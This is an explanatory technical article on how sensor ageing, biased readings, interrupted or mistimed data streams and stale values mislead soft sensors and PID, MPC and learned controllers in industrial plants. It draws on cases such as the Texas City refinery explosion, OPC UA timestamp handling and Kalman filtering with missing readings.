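# Sensor ageing, interrupted data streams and poor data quality in AI systems for industrial control

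## How a plant's measurements reach an AI system

Industrial control systems keep physical processes such as heating, mixing and power generation within set limits. They measure the process with sensors and act on it through valves, heaters and motors. Engineers call this hardware and software operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. Plants have used statistical models for many years, and machine-learning models now use the same sensor readings for estimation, forecasting and sometimes control. These readings can contain measurement faults, which are differences between the recorded value and the true physical value, whether caused by the sensor, the transmission or later data processing.

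A small imaginary plant can show where such differences arise. Liquid flows into a heated tank, reacts to form a product, and flows out. The tank should stay at 80 °C. Instruments read temperature, level and inflow once a minute. No instrument measures the concentration of the product continuously, so a model estimates it from the other readings. A second model, a controller trained by machine learning, sets the heating.

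### One reading, step by step

The temperature reading begins as the resistance of a platinum wire, which in the most common type of sensor is 100 ohms at 0 °C and about 130.9 ohms at 80 °C. A transmitter, a small electronic unit close to the tank, converts this resistance into a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA). If the transmitter's range is 0 to 100 °C, 80 °C corresponds to 16.8 mA. The scale starts at 4 mA so that a cut cable, which carries no current, is not mistaken for a reading of 0 °C.

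The current runs to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads inputs and switches outputs in a fixed cycle. The PLC digitises the current and converts it back to degrees, using a range that someone has entered. If that person entered 0 to 120 °C by mistake, the PLC converts 16.8 mA to 96 °C, which is wrong even though the wire, transmitter and cable all work perfectly.

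The value travels from the PLC over the plant network to the supervisory system, which operators watch on screens, and to the historian, the plant's time-series database. A device along the way adds a timestamp and often a quality flag that marks the reading as good, uncertain or bad. Historians commonly compress what they store, so the record may hold fewer points than the sensor delivered.

Preprocessing software then prepares the record for the model. It puts temperature, level and inflow on a common time grid, fills gaps, removes implausible points and rescales each channel. Rescaling usually means subtracting the channel's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, which can turn a small sensor error into an extreme input. A well-controlled tank almost always stays close to 80 °C, so the standard deviation may be only 0.5 °C. A thermometer that suddenly reads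 2 °C low then gives the model an input of −4, far below almost all the values in its training data. The model's output goes to an operator's screen or back along the same path to the PLC and the heater.

AI models can run at several points along this path. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, arranges AI uses by the Purdue model, a common scheme that sorts a plant's devices into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0. PLCs are at level 1, where some newer devices run small pre-trained models, for instance to detect anomalies locally. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems, and level 3 holds the historian, whose records feed models that predict maintenance needs. Large language models typically appear only at levels 4 and 5, the business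 networks. A model's level determines which errors reach it. A model inside the PLC receives the mistaken 96 °C, and a model at level 3 also receives the errors introduced by the historian's compression.

### From soft sensor to controller

The tank's concentration model is a soft sensor, or virtual sensor, which estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from others that are easy to measure. Temperature sets the speed of the reaction, and level and inflow together determine how long the liquid stays in the tank, so the three readings provide information about the product. A forecaster predicts a future reading, such as the temperature in half an hour. An anomaly detector raises an alarm when readings depart from their usual pattern. A setpoint adviser proposes a new target, such as 81 °C, which the operator can accept or reject. A direct controller moves the actuator itself.

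If the thermometer reads 2 °C too low, the soft sensor underestimates the reaction's speed by about 13 per cent, based on the chemists' rule of thumb that a reaction doubles its speed with every 10 °C rise. It therefore underestimates the concentration until a laboratory sample corrects it. The forecaster starts from the wrong temperature. The anomaly detector may correctly raise an alarm. The adviser may propose more heat, but an operator who has other reasons to think the tank is hot enough can refuse. The direct controller adds heat until the reading is 80 °C, which brings the liquid to 82 °C without anyone having decided to heat it that far.

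This last arrangement is a closed loop, which NIST defines as one where the output affects the input so as to maintain the control objective. A fault in a closed loop changes the plant and so affects the next readings. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it recommends limiting active control without a human in the loop. The agencies give no incident figures to support this judgement, but the tank example shows how such escalation can happen. Limiting the AI to an advisory role protects the plant only partly. The same guidance warns that operators may rely on AI so heavily that they miss what it misses, and if they always accept its proposals, the AI is effectively controlling the plant.

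In factories, direct control by AI often means controlling robots. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rated 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. Models of this kind can output motor commands directly. Even the best-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria. The team used a language model to help with the 48,276 ratings and validated the procedure against expert judgements.

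### PID, MPC and learned controllers

Most control loops contain no machine learning. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe PID controllers as dominant in the regulatory layer, the part of a control system that keeps process variables at their setpoints. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The controller computes the error e, which is the setpoint minus the reading, and sets the heating u to

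u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The proportional term responds to the present error, so at a reading of 78 °C it adds heat for the missing 2 degrees. The integral term adds up past errors and keeps raising the heating while any shortfall remains, which is why a PID loop normally settles with the reading exactly on the setpoint. The derivative term responds to how fast the error changes and damps overshoot. Engineers tune the constants Kp, Ki and Kd to the plant. The formula's only information about the state of the tank comes from the one reading.

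Model predictive control (MPC) adds an explicit model of the process. Every minute, the software starts from the latest readings and predicts the temperature over, say, the next 30 minutes under different heating plans. It picks the plan with the lowest total score, typically the squared distances from 80 °C plus a penalty for abrupt changes in heating. It can also respect limits, such as the heater's maximum power or a ceiling of 85 °C. It applies only the first step of the plan, then repeats the calculation with the next readings. Bloor and colleagues identify computing effort, the treatment of uncertainty and strongly nonlinear processes as weaknesses of MPC. A faulty thermometer gives MPC a wrong starting point, so the software may keep the computed temperature below 85 °C while the liquid is already hotter than that.

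The tank's learned controller comes from reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, often in a simulation, and adjusts a policy to lower the total penalty over time. The policy is the rule that maps the state of the plant to an action. In the notation of a tutorial by Bloor and colleagues, the policy draws an action u from π(u | x), where x is the state, and the plant then moves to a new state that depends on x, u and chance. Their example resembles the tank, with a state consisting of temperature and concentration. A high coolant flow has a 90 per cent probability of lowering the temperature from medium to low and a 10 per cent probability of leaving it unchanged. Chance affects only the process in this example. The policy always receives the true x, whereas a real plant can supply only readings of it, and the tutorial assigns incomplete observation to a specialised branch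 of the field.

The same survey points out that standard reinforcement learning also lacks two properties that plant engineers expect: guaranteed loop stability and setpoint tracking without a lasting offset. Many projects therefore keep established control and add learning to it. Some train a model to tune the PID constants, and others build the PID formula into the policy network. In another design, a learned scheduler chooses economic setpoints and an MPC system below it enforces the limits.

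Engineers keep the safety shutdown system separate from whatever controls the temperature. In the tank, this system has its own thermometer, logic and switch, and it only cuts the heating at a fixed limit, say 95 °C. If it shared the controller's thermometer, a reading stuck at 79 °C would make the controller keep heating and would also stop the shutdown system from acting. NIST lists interference with safety systems among the incidents that could endanger human life, and CISA advises almost categorically against letting AI such as large language models make safety decisions. Separation guards against disaster but does little for the product, because the shutdown system does not act when the tank is well below the limit, for example at 82 °C.

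### Wrong values, wrong timing, missing values

A value is wrong when it differs from the physical quantity at the moment of measurement. A bias is a constant offset, like the 2 °C above. A drift is an offset that grows slowly, typically as the sensor ages. A stuck sensor keeps reporting one value while the true value changes. Random noise and the mistyped range in the PLC also produce wrong values.

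A timing error matches a correct reading to the wrong moment. If inflow readings reach the model five minutes behind temperature readings, the model pairs each temperature with the tank's inflow from five minutes earlier. A stale value is an old reading that a screen still shows, or a program still uses, as if it were current.

A value is missing when no new reading arrives at all. A period of this kind, on one channel or several, is a gap.

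A fault can change type as data moves through the plant. Suppose the network drops ten temperature readings. The supervisory screen keeps showing the last reading, so the operators see a stale value. The preprocessing software fills the gap with estimates, a step called imputation, in this case by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side. If the temperature rose and fell again during the gap, the model receives wrong values that are not marked as estimates. Someone who examines only the model's input will look for the fault in the thermometer rather than the network.

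In a process change, by contrast, the plant changes and the sensors report it correctly. For example, colder feed comes in, a pump wears, or deposits build up on the heater (fouling) so that the tank needs more power to stay at 80 °C. Retraining the model on recent data can be right after a process change, but after a measurement fault it builds the error into the model. The two can look alike from the control room. If the heater fouls or the thermometer drifts low, heating power rises gradually while the reading stays at 80 °C.

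*Artificial Intelligence in Industry 4.0* (Windmann, Schieseck and colleagues, 2024), a review of obstacles to industrial AI, makes a similar distinction. It lists noise, missing values and incorrect timestamps as data quality problems, and traces them to sensor malfunctions and delays in the data. It treats wear and operational modifications separately, as changes in the data that reduce a model's performance. The terms in this area are easy to confuse. CISA uses "AI model drift" to mean that a model loses accuracy because new data, for example after a change in production, no longer resemble its training data. This can happen even when the sensors work correctly.

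### Data problems in surveys of industrial AI

Windmann and colleagues reviewed what holds AI back in industry. They searched three academic search engines, added standards from international and German bodies, followed up references, and kept 55 sources. Data quality and data availability were among the most frequently named of the 16 challenges they extracted. These counts reflect what authors write about, and they also depend on how the sources were chosen, since "challenges" was a search term and the team's own projects helped to guide the selection. The review also cites a 2023 survey by the Boston Consulting Group in which 89 per cent of manufacturers considered AI essential, 68 per cent had begun to implement it and 16 per cent of those had met their targets, or about one manufacturer in nine overall. Windmann and colleagues link the shortfall partly to infrastructure and missing expertise,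 so it is not a measure of bad data.

*Data issues in industrial AI systems* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a review of reviews. The team searched three databases for peer-reviewed review articles in English from 2014 to August 2024 and kept 32 after two authors independently screened the results. The paper uses "industrial" broadly, as six of the 32 reviews concern healthcare and a seventh concerns radiation oncology. The team identified 82 data issues in the reviews and sorted them into seven stages of the data's life. Half of the issues (41) fall under preprocessing and 16 under data collection.

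Only 13 of the 41 entries come under incomplete data, inaccurate data or outliers, the headings closest to measurement faults. Most of the others concern problems such as wrong labels, rare classes or too many variables. Late readings appear in only one of the 41, an entry from a review of machining that lists intermittent sampling delay together with inaccurate values. The total of 82 does not measure how common a problem is, since near-identical complaints about scarce data are each counted separately.

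Both studies support the claim that researchers regard data as a main obstacle, but neither measured how often sensors in running plants go wrong or what controllers did when that happened. Li and colleagues add that existing research focuses more on historical data than on live sensor readings, which are the only data the tank's controller can use.

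## How sensors age and fail, and how a control loop can hide it

The resistance of the platinum wire in the tank's thermometer rises by about 0.38 ohms for each degree Celsius. If something other than temperature adds 0.46 ohms, the transmitter reports a temperature 1.2 °C too high. Years of vibration, heating and cooling can cause this error by straining the wire, which raises its resistance. Moisture in the insulation gives the current a second path, which lowers the measured resistance and makes the thermometer read low. Other sensors age in different ways, which cause different kinds of error in the data a model receives.

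### What ages inside a sensor

A thermocouple is two wires of different alloys joined at one end. It produces a small voltage that depends on the temperature difference between the joint and the other end, about 41 microvolts per degree for the common type K. Heat slowly changes the alloys. This hardly matters at 80 °C, but in hot gas with little oxygen, for example, the chromium in one wire oxidises, the voltage drops and the thermocouple reads low. The voltage arises along the stretch of wire where the temperature changes, often where the wire passes through a furnace wall. A technician who moves an aged thermocouple to a calibration bath may therefore measure a different error from the one it had in the plant.

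A pH electrode produces a voltage across a thin glass membrane, ideally about 59 millivolts for each pH unit away from 7. This voltage falls as the glass ages. If it falls to 55 millivolts per unit and the transmitter still divides by 59, the electrode gives 165 millivolts instead of 177 in an acid of pH 4, and the display shows 4.2. The electrode still reads correctly at pH 7, so testing it only in a neutral solution will not reveal the error. If process liquid seeps into the electrode's reference cell, the reading shifts by the same amount everywhere on the scale.

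Many detectors for flammable gas burn a little of the gas on a heated catalyst and measure the extra heat. Silicone vapour, which some sealants and lubricants give off, coats and poisons the catalyst, so the detector reads too low when gas arrives. Because the detector is in clean air nearly all the time and still correctly reads zero there, only a test with a known gas mixture reveals the fault.

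Pressure transmitters work by measuring how far a thin diaphragm bends. Overpressure and repeated temperature changes can leave the diaphragm slightly deformed, which shifts the zero point. Plants often use the same instrument to measure level, by dividing the liquid's pressure at the bottom of the tank by gravity and by a density that someone has entered. If heat makes the liquid 5 per cent less dense than the entered value, the level reads 5 per cent low even if the diaphragm is undamaged.

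One common flow meter, the orifice plate, measures the pressure drop across a plate with a sharp-edged hole. Particles in the liquid gradually round the edge, which lets the liquid pass more easily and reduces the pressure drop at a given flow. Flow is proportional to the square root of the pressure drop, so a 4 per cent smaller pressure drop makes the meter read 2 per cent low.

How fast does all this happen? Earlier studies, which Ketmaneechairat (2026), in *A Time-to-Failure Aligned Methodological Framework for Sensor Degradation Analysis*, summarises, mostly describe the shape of the drift. It is predominantly linear in pressure sensors, linear in pH sensors, and linear or exponential in gas sensors. Sensors of one type tend to share the shape and differ in the parameters, so a rate from one plant is a poor guide to another. A technician can find the rate for a particular instrument by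 comparing it with a reference before adjusting it, and the calibration interval follows from that. If a thermometer drifts by 1.2 °C a year and the process tolerates an error of 0.5 °C, it needs calibration every five months. (The 1.2 °C is an assumed figure, and a high one for platinum at 80 °C.)

Ketmaneechairat also applies the phrase "sensor degradation" to trends in the readings of engines that run until they fail. Those trends come from wear in the engine, not in the sensors, so they are process changes.

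### Faults as formulas

In *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024) trace sensor faults to ageing, wear, physical damage and electrical interference, and sort them into nine types. Simple formulas describe most of the common faults. In the table, x is the true signal, y is the recorded reading, and t is the time since the fault began.

| Fault | Reading | Possible physical cause |
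|---|---|---|
| Bias | y = x + b | Shifted zero of a pressure transmitter |
| Linear drift | y = x + r · t | Steady ageing, or deposits building up in a sample line |
| Scaling | y = a · x | Worn orifice plate, or wrong density in a level transmitter |
| Noise | y = x + ε, with ε random around 0 | Poor grounding, electromagnetic interference |
| Spikes | y = x + m · δ, with m occasionally 1 and otherwise 0 | Loose contact, or a large motor switching on nearby |
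| Clipping | y = x between the limits L and H, otherwise the nearer limit | Measuring range too narrow for the process |
| Stuck value | y = c | Blocked pressure line, frozen electronics |

Some of the real faults above belong in more than one row. The ageing pH electrode, for example, combines a scaling fault around pH 7 with a bias from its reference cell.

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, use formulas of this kind to test soft sensors on faulty inputs. They build on two older taxonomies. By their account, Balaban and colleagues (2009) mapped the failure mechanisms of eight sensor types, including thermocouples and resistance thermometers, to five categories: bias, drift, scaling, noise and hard faults. Jesus and colleagues (2017) found a similar set in wireless sensor networks, but added clipping and outliers and had no separate category for scaling.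 Brandt and colleagues take this agreement as confirmation that faults follow from the physics of the sensor and recur across industries. However, the agreement covers only the shapes of the faults, and their rates and frequencies still depend on the plant.

To compare faults of different strength, the team gives each formula a severity s from 0 to 1. They first rescale the input channels to a standard deviation of 1, then add a bias of 3s, so the largest bias is three standard deviations. The tank's temperature has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, so its largest bias is 1.5 °C, and a thermometer that reads 1.2 °C high has a severity of 0.8. Each test corrupts one channel and leaves the others clean.

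Rescaling changes what some of the formulas mean. A real gain error of 2 per cent adds about 1.6 °C to every reading around 80 °C, so it looks almost like a bias. In the benchmark, the scaling formula multiplies values that have already been rescaled to an average of zero, so it magnifies the fluctuations without changing the average.

These formulas are also limited because they all compute each reading from the true value at the same moment. Jombo and colleagues' nine fault types include hysteresis, in which the output also depends on past inputs and may lag behind. Deposits on a thermometer's sheath cause a similar lag. If the sheath has a response time of 5 minutes and the tank heats up by 1 °C a minute during start-up, the thermometer reads about 5 °C low. Once the temperature is steady, it reads correctly again. A model can therefore pass every test in the table and still handle this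 lag badly.

### A year of drift in a four-day window

If the tank's forecaster takes the last 96 hours of readings as input, a thermometer that drifts by 1.2 °C a year moves by 1.2 × 96 / 8,760 = 0.013 °C in that window. The tank's ordinary fluctuations are nearly 40 times larger. Within each window, what a maintenance engineer calls drift is therefore practically a constant bias in the model's input: 0 °C when the thermometer is new, 0.6 °C after six months and 1.2 °C after a year.

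The drift in the benchmark of Brandt and colleagues is much faster. It grows from zero to its full size within each window. For the tank, the lowest severity tested, 0.05, would mean 0.075 °C in four days, or almost 7 °C a year. The highest would mean 1.5 °C in four days, or about 137 °C a year. A sample line that clogs over a weekend might drift this fast, but an ageing thermometer does not. A model's results for bias are therefore a better first guide to how it will cope with an old thermometer.

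In the controlled tank, a year of readings is a flat line at 80 °C, however far the thermometer has drifted. Looking for a slope over a longer period would therefore not reveal the drift, though it might in a tank without temperature control.

### Why the display still shows 80.0 °C

The reason lies in the integral term of the PID formula, which lets the tank settle only when the reading equals the setpoint. With a bias b, the reading is T + b, where T is the temperature of the liquid. Hence

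T + b = 80, or T = 80 − b

With b = 1.2, the liquid settles at 78.8 °C while the display shows 80.0 °C. Any controller with integral action brings the liquid to 78.8 °C, however it is tuned, if it keeps the loop stable and the heater stays within its limits.

The next table shows the tank over a year of steady drift. We assume that the feed enters at 20 °C at a constant rate and that the heater only has to warm this feed. We calculated the reaction speeds from the rule that a 10 °C rise doubles the speed.

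| Month | Display | Liquid | Heating power | Reaction speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 °C | 80.0 °C | 100 % | 100 % |
| 3 | 80.0 °C | 79.7 °C | 99.5 % | 98 % |
| 6 | 80.0 °C | 79.4 °C | 99 % | 96 % |
| 12 | 80.0 °C | 78.8 °C | 98 % | 92 % |

The error no longer shows in the temperature readings, but it has a small effect on the heating power. Slightly warmer feed or a slightly lower inflow would have the same effect, so an operator has little reason to suspect the thermometer.

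A sudden bias is easier to notice at first. If it raises the reading from 80 °C to 81.2 °C, the controller cuts the heating, and the reading falls back to 80 °C as the liquid cools. On the trend screen, this looks like a disturbance that the controller handled well.

Slow drift leaves almost no trace of this kind, and the formula shows how little. For the reading to stay level, the liquid has to cool at the drift rate r. The heating must then fall at the rate r/K, where K is the number of degrees by which one extra per cent of heating eventually warms the tank. Once the error is constant, only the integral term still changes the heating, at the rate Ki · e. The error therefore settles at

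e = −r / (K · Ki)

With a process gain K of 1 °C/% and an integral gain Ki of 0.1 %/(°C·min), a sensor drift of 1.2 °C a year holds the reading about 0.00002 °C above the setpoint, a difference far too small for any display to show.

A controller with only a proportional term hides part of the bias. If K · Kp is 4, it hides four fifths: the liquid cools by 0.96 °C and the display shows 80.24 °C. MPC usually hides all of it. When the reading differs from the temperature its process model predicts, common MPC software treats the difference as an unmeasured disturbance and corrects the heating plan for it. This removes the offset if the disturbance is real, but if the thermometer is wrong, the display returns to the setpoint while the liquid's actual temperature moves away from it.

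### Learned controllers and the data they leave behind

A learned controller's response to the bias depends on its training. Suppose it was trained in a simulation where the reading always equalled the true temperature, and it was penalised for every departure from 80 °C. In the plant, the software can compute that penalty only from the reading. If the controller keeps learning there, its penalty is lowest when the reading is 80 °C and the liquid is at 78.8 °C, so further training makes it better at holding the wrong temperature.

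If the learning has stopped, the policy may have no integral term that forces the reading to the setpoint, since standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee tracking without an offset. The liquid might settle at 78.8 °C or at some other temperature. If the policy's inputs also include recent heating power, it receives a reading of 80 °C at 98 per cent of the usual power. In training, this combination occurred only with warm feed or low inflow, so the policy may react as if the feed were warm. Engineers can calculate the final temperature under the PID controller with one line of algebra, but they have to test the learned controller to find it.

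The historian stores the readings, so its record shows 80.0 °C all year. Suppose engineers retrain the soft sensor on this record, with laboratory samples as the target. The samples contain less and less product because the reaction has slowed by 8 per cent, but the recorded temperature never changes. The retrained model will link the decline to something else that changed during the year, such as the level in the tank, or it will fit an average and miss the decline.

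Then a technician replaces the thermometer. The controller brings the liquid back from 78.8 to 80 °C and the reaction speeds up by almost 9 per cent. The soft sensor's temperature input is still 80.0 °C, so the model now underestimates the concentration. The repair looks like a new fault to anyone watching the soft sensor. Unless someone has stored the date of the replacement with the data, nobody can explain the jump from the record.

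A simulation fitted to the same record will also be wrong. According to the record, 98 per cent of the usual power heated the feed from 20 to 80 °C, but the liquid really reached only 78.8 °C. The simulated heater is therefore about 2 per cent too strong, and a controller trained in it will tend to heat too little.

Tests on held-back historian data will not reveal these errors if the held-back data contain the same bias. The forecaster may score very well, because a reading that the controller holds at 80 °C is easy to predict. Detecting the 1.2 °C error requires a measurement from outside the control loop. The tank's shutdown system already has a separate thermometer, which would read 78.8 °C while the control sensor reads 80 °C.

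### Bias and drift in a simulated oil fractionator

In *An Embedded Fault Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation System* (2025), Alhamad, Abubaker and colleagues tested sensor bias and drift under PI control (PID without the derivative term) and under MPC. They simulated a heavy oil fractionator, a column that separates oil into products by boiling range, using a control problem that Shell presented at a workshop in 1987. The faulty instrument was an analyser for the end point of the top product, roughly the temperature at which the last of it boils off. The team attributes bias in such analysers mainly to contaminated samples, and drift to material that slowly builds up in sensors and sample lines.

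At minute 900 of the simulation, the team added a bias of 0.5 to the end-point reading. In a separate run, it added a drift that grew to 0.5 by minute 1100. Both faults ended at minute 1100. The specification's upper limit for this quality variable is also 0.5, so a controller that hid the whole bias would move the real product by an amount equal to that limit.

Under either controller, a statistical check that compared the reading with related channels flagged the bias at minute 905 and the drift at minute 925, when the drift error had grown to about 0.06. The system then corrected the reading or replaced it with an estimate. The paper's abstract states that the bias was compensated 905 minutes after the fault, but the results show that 905 is the time on the simulation clock, five minutes after the fault.

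These quick detections came before feedback could hide the fault. In the fractionator's equations, a change in a flow or in the heat supply takes at least 27 minutes to reach the top end point. Both alarms came sooner than that, so the real end point had not yet responded to the false reading. Alhamad and colleagues do not report how far it would have moved without a correction, so the experiment does not measure masking. The fault also lasted only 200 minutes, whereas the PI loop needed 600 minutes to settle after an ordinary change of setpoint.

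Ageing would be harder to detect. A drift that took a year to reach 0.5 would be about 2,600 times slower than the simulated one, so the controller would have time to follow it fully. If the check still needed an error of 0.06, the alarm would come after six and a half weeks, when the product was already off by about 0.06. Even this estimate assumes that nothing else in the column changes in the meantime.

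After a setpoint change, the end point took about 400 minutes to reach its new value under PI control, and about 200 minutes to complete 90 per cent of the change under MPC. Alhamad and colleagues reasonably count the faster response as an advantage of MPC, but a faster controller would also hide a sensor bias sooner, leaving less time in which the reading looks abnormal. The study did not include a learned controller.

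### The level transmitter at Texas City

A wrong reading can also look right for reasons unrelated to feedback. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a distillation tower had overfilled it while the display showed a falling level. Human operators ran the start-up with conventional instruments and control software, without AI.

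The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the events. The tower was 52 metres tall, but its level transmitter covered only 1.5 metres near the bottom. Operators routinely filled the tower to the top of that range during start-up because the level usually dropped later. That morning the valve that should have let liquid out was closed, probably because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full.

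| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 99 % | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93 % | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88 % | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80 % | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78 % | 2.4 m | 48 m |

At 13:14 the liquid spilled over the top into the vapour pipe and on through the relief valves. Six minutes later the vapour cloud exploded.

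Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020) note in *Texas City Refinery explosion* that the level instrument was a displacer. A heavy body hangs in the liquid, and the transmitter infers the level from the body's buoyancy, which depends on how much of it is submerged and on the liquid's density. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found outdated data sheets with the wrong density, which had probably led to a wrong calibration.

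Density also probably explains why the reading fell. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* reports that BP's own investigators found the transmitter was fully submerged. Once the body is submerged, more liquid adds no buoyancy, and the reading can change only with the liquid's density. The furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, so the indicated level fell while the real level rose. The standard clipping formula does not reproduce this fall, because it would have held the reading at its upper limit.

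The operator at the control board had several reasons to trust the level reading on his display. He expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, and when a separate high-level alarm failed to sound, he took its silence as confirmation. He could not check the level by eye because the sight glass had been too dirty to read for years. The outlet flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when little or nothing was. The feed rate alone was enough to show that the level reading was wrong. At 20,000 barrels a day, about 2,600 barrels, or roughly 70 per cent of the tower's volume, entered in the three hours before any liquid left. The control system did not calculate the balance between inflow and outflow, and it showed them on different screens.

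Operators had reported before the start-up that the transmitter was inaccurate, and supervisors had postponed the repair. Ageing was not established as the cause of the error. The Board also identified fatigue, understaffing, inadequate training and years of cost-cutting as factors, so a working transmitter would have removed only one of many problems.

The case also differs from the tank in that no control loop was acting on the level. The start-up procedure called for the outlet valve to be in automatic mode with a setting of 50 per cent. Ten minutes before the overflow, the false reading was still 78 per cent, so a level controller would presumably have kept the valve open and let liquid out. If the transmitter had shown less than 50 per cent, the same controller would have closed the valve and filled the tower by itself.

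## Interrupted, late and misaligned data streams

A tank's level transmitter can work correctly while the level shown on the screen is ten minutes old. The PLC, the network or a gateway (a small computer that collects readings from several devices and forwards them) can stop, fall behind or give the reading a wrong timestamp.

### How readings go missing or arrive late

The simplest cause of an interrupted data stream is a network outage. A failed switch or damaged cable stops the data for minutes or hours, while radio interference may block single readings from a wireless sensor. Restarting a gateway, for instance after a software update, cuts off every channel behind it at once. If a tank's level and flow readings share a gateway, operators lose both the level and the flows they could have used to calculate it.

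Many gateways store readings during an outage and send them afterwards to fill the gap in the historian, a practice called backfilling. Some devices also send readings in batches. In both cases, every reading eventually arrives, but often too late for a controller to use.

A clock error shifts one channel against the others. A quartz clock with a typical error of 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day, or more than ten minutes a year if nothing synchronises it. If the clock that timestamps the level is ten minutes slow, the archive shows the level rising ten minutes before the inflow increases. A forecaster trained on that archive can learn to predict the inflow from the level, but this cannot work in the live plant. Devices that log local time add another error every autumn, when one hour occurs twice.

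Some devices save traffic by sending a reading only when the value has changed by more than a set amount, called the deadband. With a deadband of 1 cm, a level transmitter on a calm tank may send nothing for an hour. A gap in the data from such a device can mean either a steady level or a broken connection.

### Why a held value looks like a steady process

On a trend display, a held last value draws a horizontal line, and so does a well-controlled tank.

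A controller keeps acting on the held value. If the last temperature before an outage was 79.8 °C, the PID controller receives an error of 0.2 °C every minute. With the integral gain of 0.1 %/(°C·min) from the drift example, it adds 0.02 per cent of heating a minute, or 1.2 per cent in an hour. That is enough to eventually warm the tank by 1.2 °C, while the screen still shows 79.8 °C.

A program can use timestamps to detect a stale value, but only if it reads the right one. The OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue* defines two timestamps for each value in OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging plant data. The source timestamp is when the value last changed, according to the device's clock. The server timestamp is when the server received the value or when it was last known to be accurate. In the standard's example, a device checks its value every half second and last sent an update, 1.234,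 three minutes ago. As long as the connection is good, the server keeps showing 1.234 and renews the server timestamp every half second. A program that rejected every value with an old source timestamp would discard this correct reading.

If the connection fails, the server may keep the last good value and mark it as uncertain. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes*, the server timestamp then shows only when the server last checked the connection, and the time when the value was last known to be true is no longer available. A program that needs the value's age must therefore have already stored that time.

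| Situation | Quality flag | Source timestamp | Server timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level steady, connection working | Good | Last change of the value | Current |
| Connection lost, server aware of it | Uncertain, last usable value | Time of the loss or of the last attempt to recover | Last check of the connection |
| Measuring program frozen, connection working | Good | Last change of the value | Current |

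When a measuring program freezes, it produces the same entries as a steady level would. The flag may not help distinguish the two, since the standard requires servers without status information to return "good" for everything.

A heartbeat is a signal that arrives at fixed intervals whether or not the value has changed. OPC UA has one for its subscriptions, through which programs receive updates. The OPC Foundation's *5.14.1 Subscription model* describes how the server sends an empty keep-alive message when it has had nothing new to report for a set number of cycles. Messages are numbered so that the receiver can detect a missing one. In *OPC-UA client*, a forum thread about Inductive Automation's supervisory software Ignition, the keep-alive interval is 60 seconds and a watchdog raises the alarm after 125 per cent of that, or 75 seconds. A 75-second delay suits a tank with one reading a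 minute but would be far too slow for a pressure loop that acts every second.

Keep-alive messages prove only that the subscription works. Engineers can detect a frozen program by having it increase a counter in every cycle and send the counter with the readings. If the counter stops, the readings are stale, regardless of how they are flagged.

### Estimating without readings

Once the software has recognised a reading as missing, an estimator can continue from a model of the process. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with each new reading and weights them by their uncertainty. For a single quantity x, measured as a deviation from its normal value, the model is

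x(next) = a · x + w, with the reading y = x + v

The number a is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one time step. The disturbance w has variance q, and the measurement noise v has variance r. The filter tracks an estimate of x and the variance P of its error. Each prediction changes the variance to

P' = a²P + q

If a reading arrives, the filter moves the estimate towards it by a fraction G = P'/(P' + r) of the difference, and the variance shrinks to (1 − G)P'.

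*Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) replaces a missing reading with a dummy reading whose noise variance goes to infinity. The gain G then goes to zero, so the filter keeps the prediction as its estimate and P' as its variance. With a = 1, the estimate during a gap is the same as a held last value, but the filter also tracks the variance P, which grows with every missing reading. If software feeds copies of the last reading into the filter as though they were new readings, P shrinks although no information has arrived.

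Can P grow without limit? In an unstable process, where |a| is greater than 1, a deviation grows by itself. An example is a reactor whose reaction releases heat and runs faster as it gets hotter. Every missing reading multiplies the variance by a² and adds q. If readings arrive independently with probability λ, the chance of a gap at least n readings long is (1 − λ)ⁿ, so gaps of length n contribute to the average variance roughly in proportion to [a²(1 − λ)]ⁿ. These contributions add up to a finite number only if a²(1 − λ) is less than 1, that is, if

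λ > 1 − 1/a²

For a = 1.25, more than 36 per cent of the readings must arrive for the expected variance to stay bounded. The result assumes a linear process with known a, q and r, Gaussian noise, and independent losses. The filter must also have a record of which readings are missing. Sinopoli and colleagues treat a long delay as a loss.

The expected variance of the prediction can stay bounded and still be large. In an example with |a| = 1.25, q = 1 and r = 2.5, the variance settles at about 3.2 if every reading arrives. If only 40 per cent arrive, just above the threshold for staying bounded, the formulas of Sinopoli and colleagues give an expected variance between 16 and 40.

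The threshold also depends on the choice of average. Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, shows that the mean absolute error stays bounded above an arrival probability of 1 − 1/|a|, which is 20 per cent for a = 1.25. At 30 per cent, the mean absolute error is finite but the mean squared error is infinite, because squaring gives much more weight to rare, very long gaps. A plant does not suddenly behave differently at the 36 per cent threshold. It is more useful for a plant engineer to know how likely the variance is to stay below a chosen limit, and Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010) frame the problem this way in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*.

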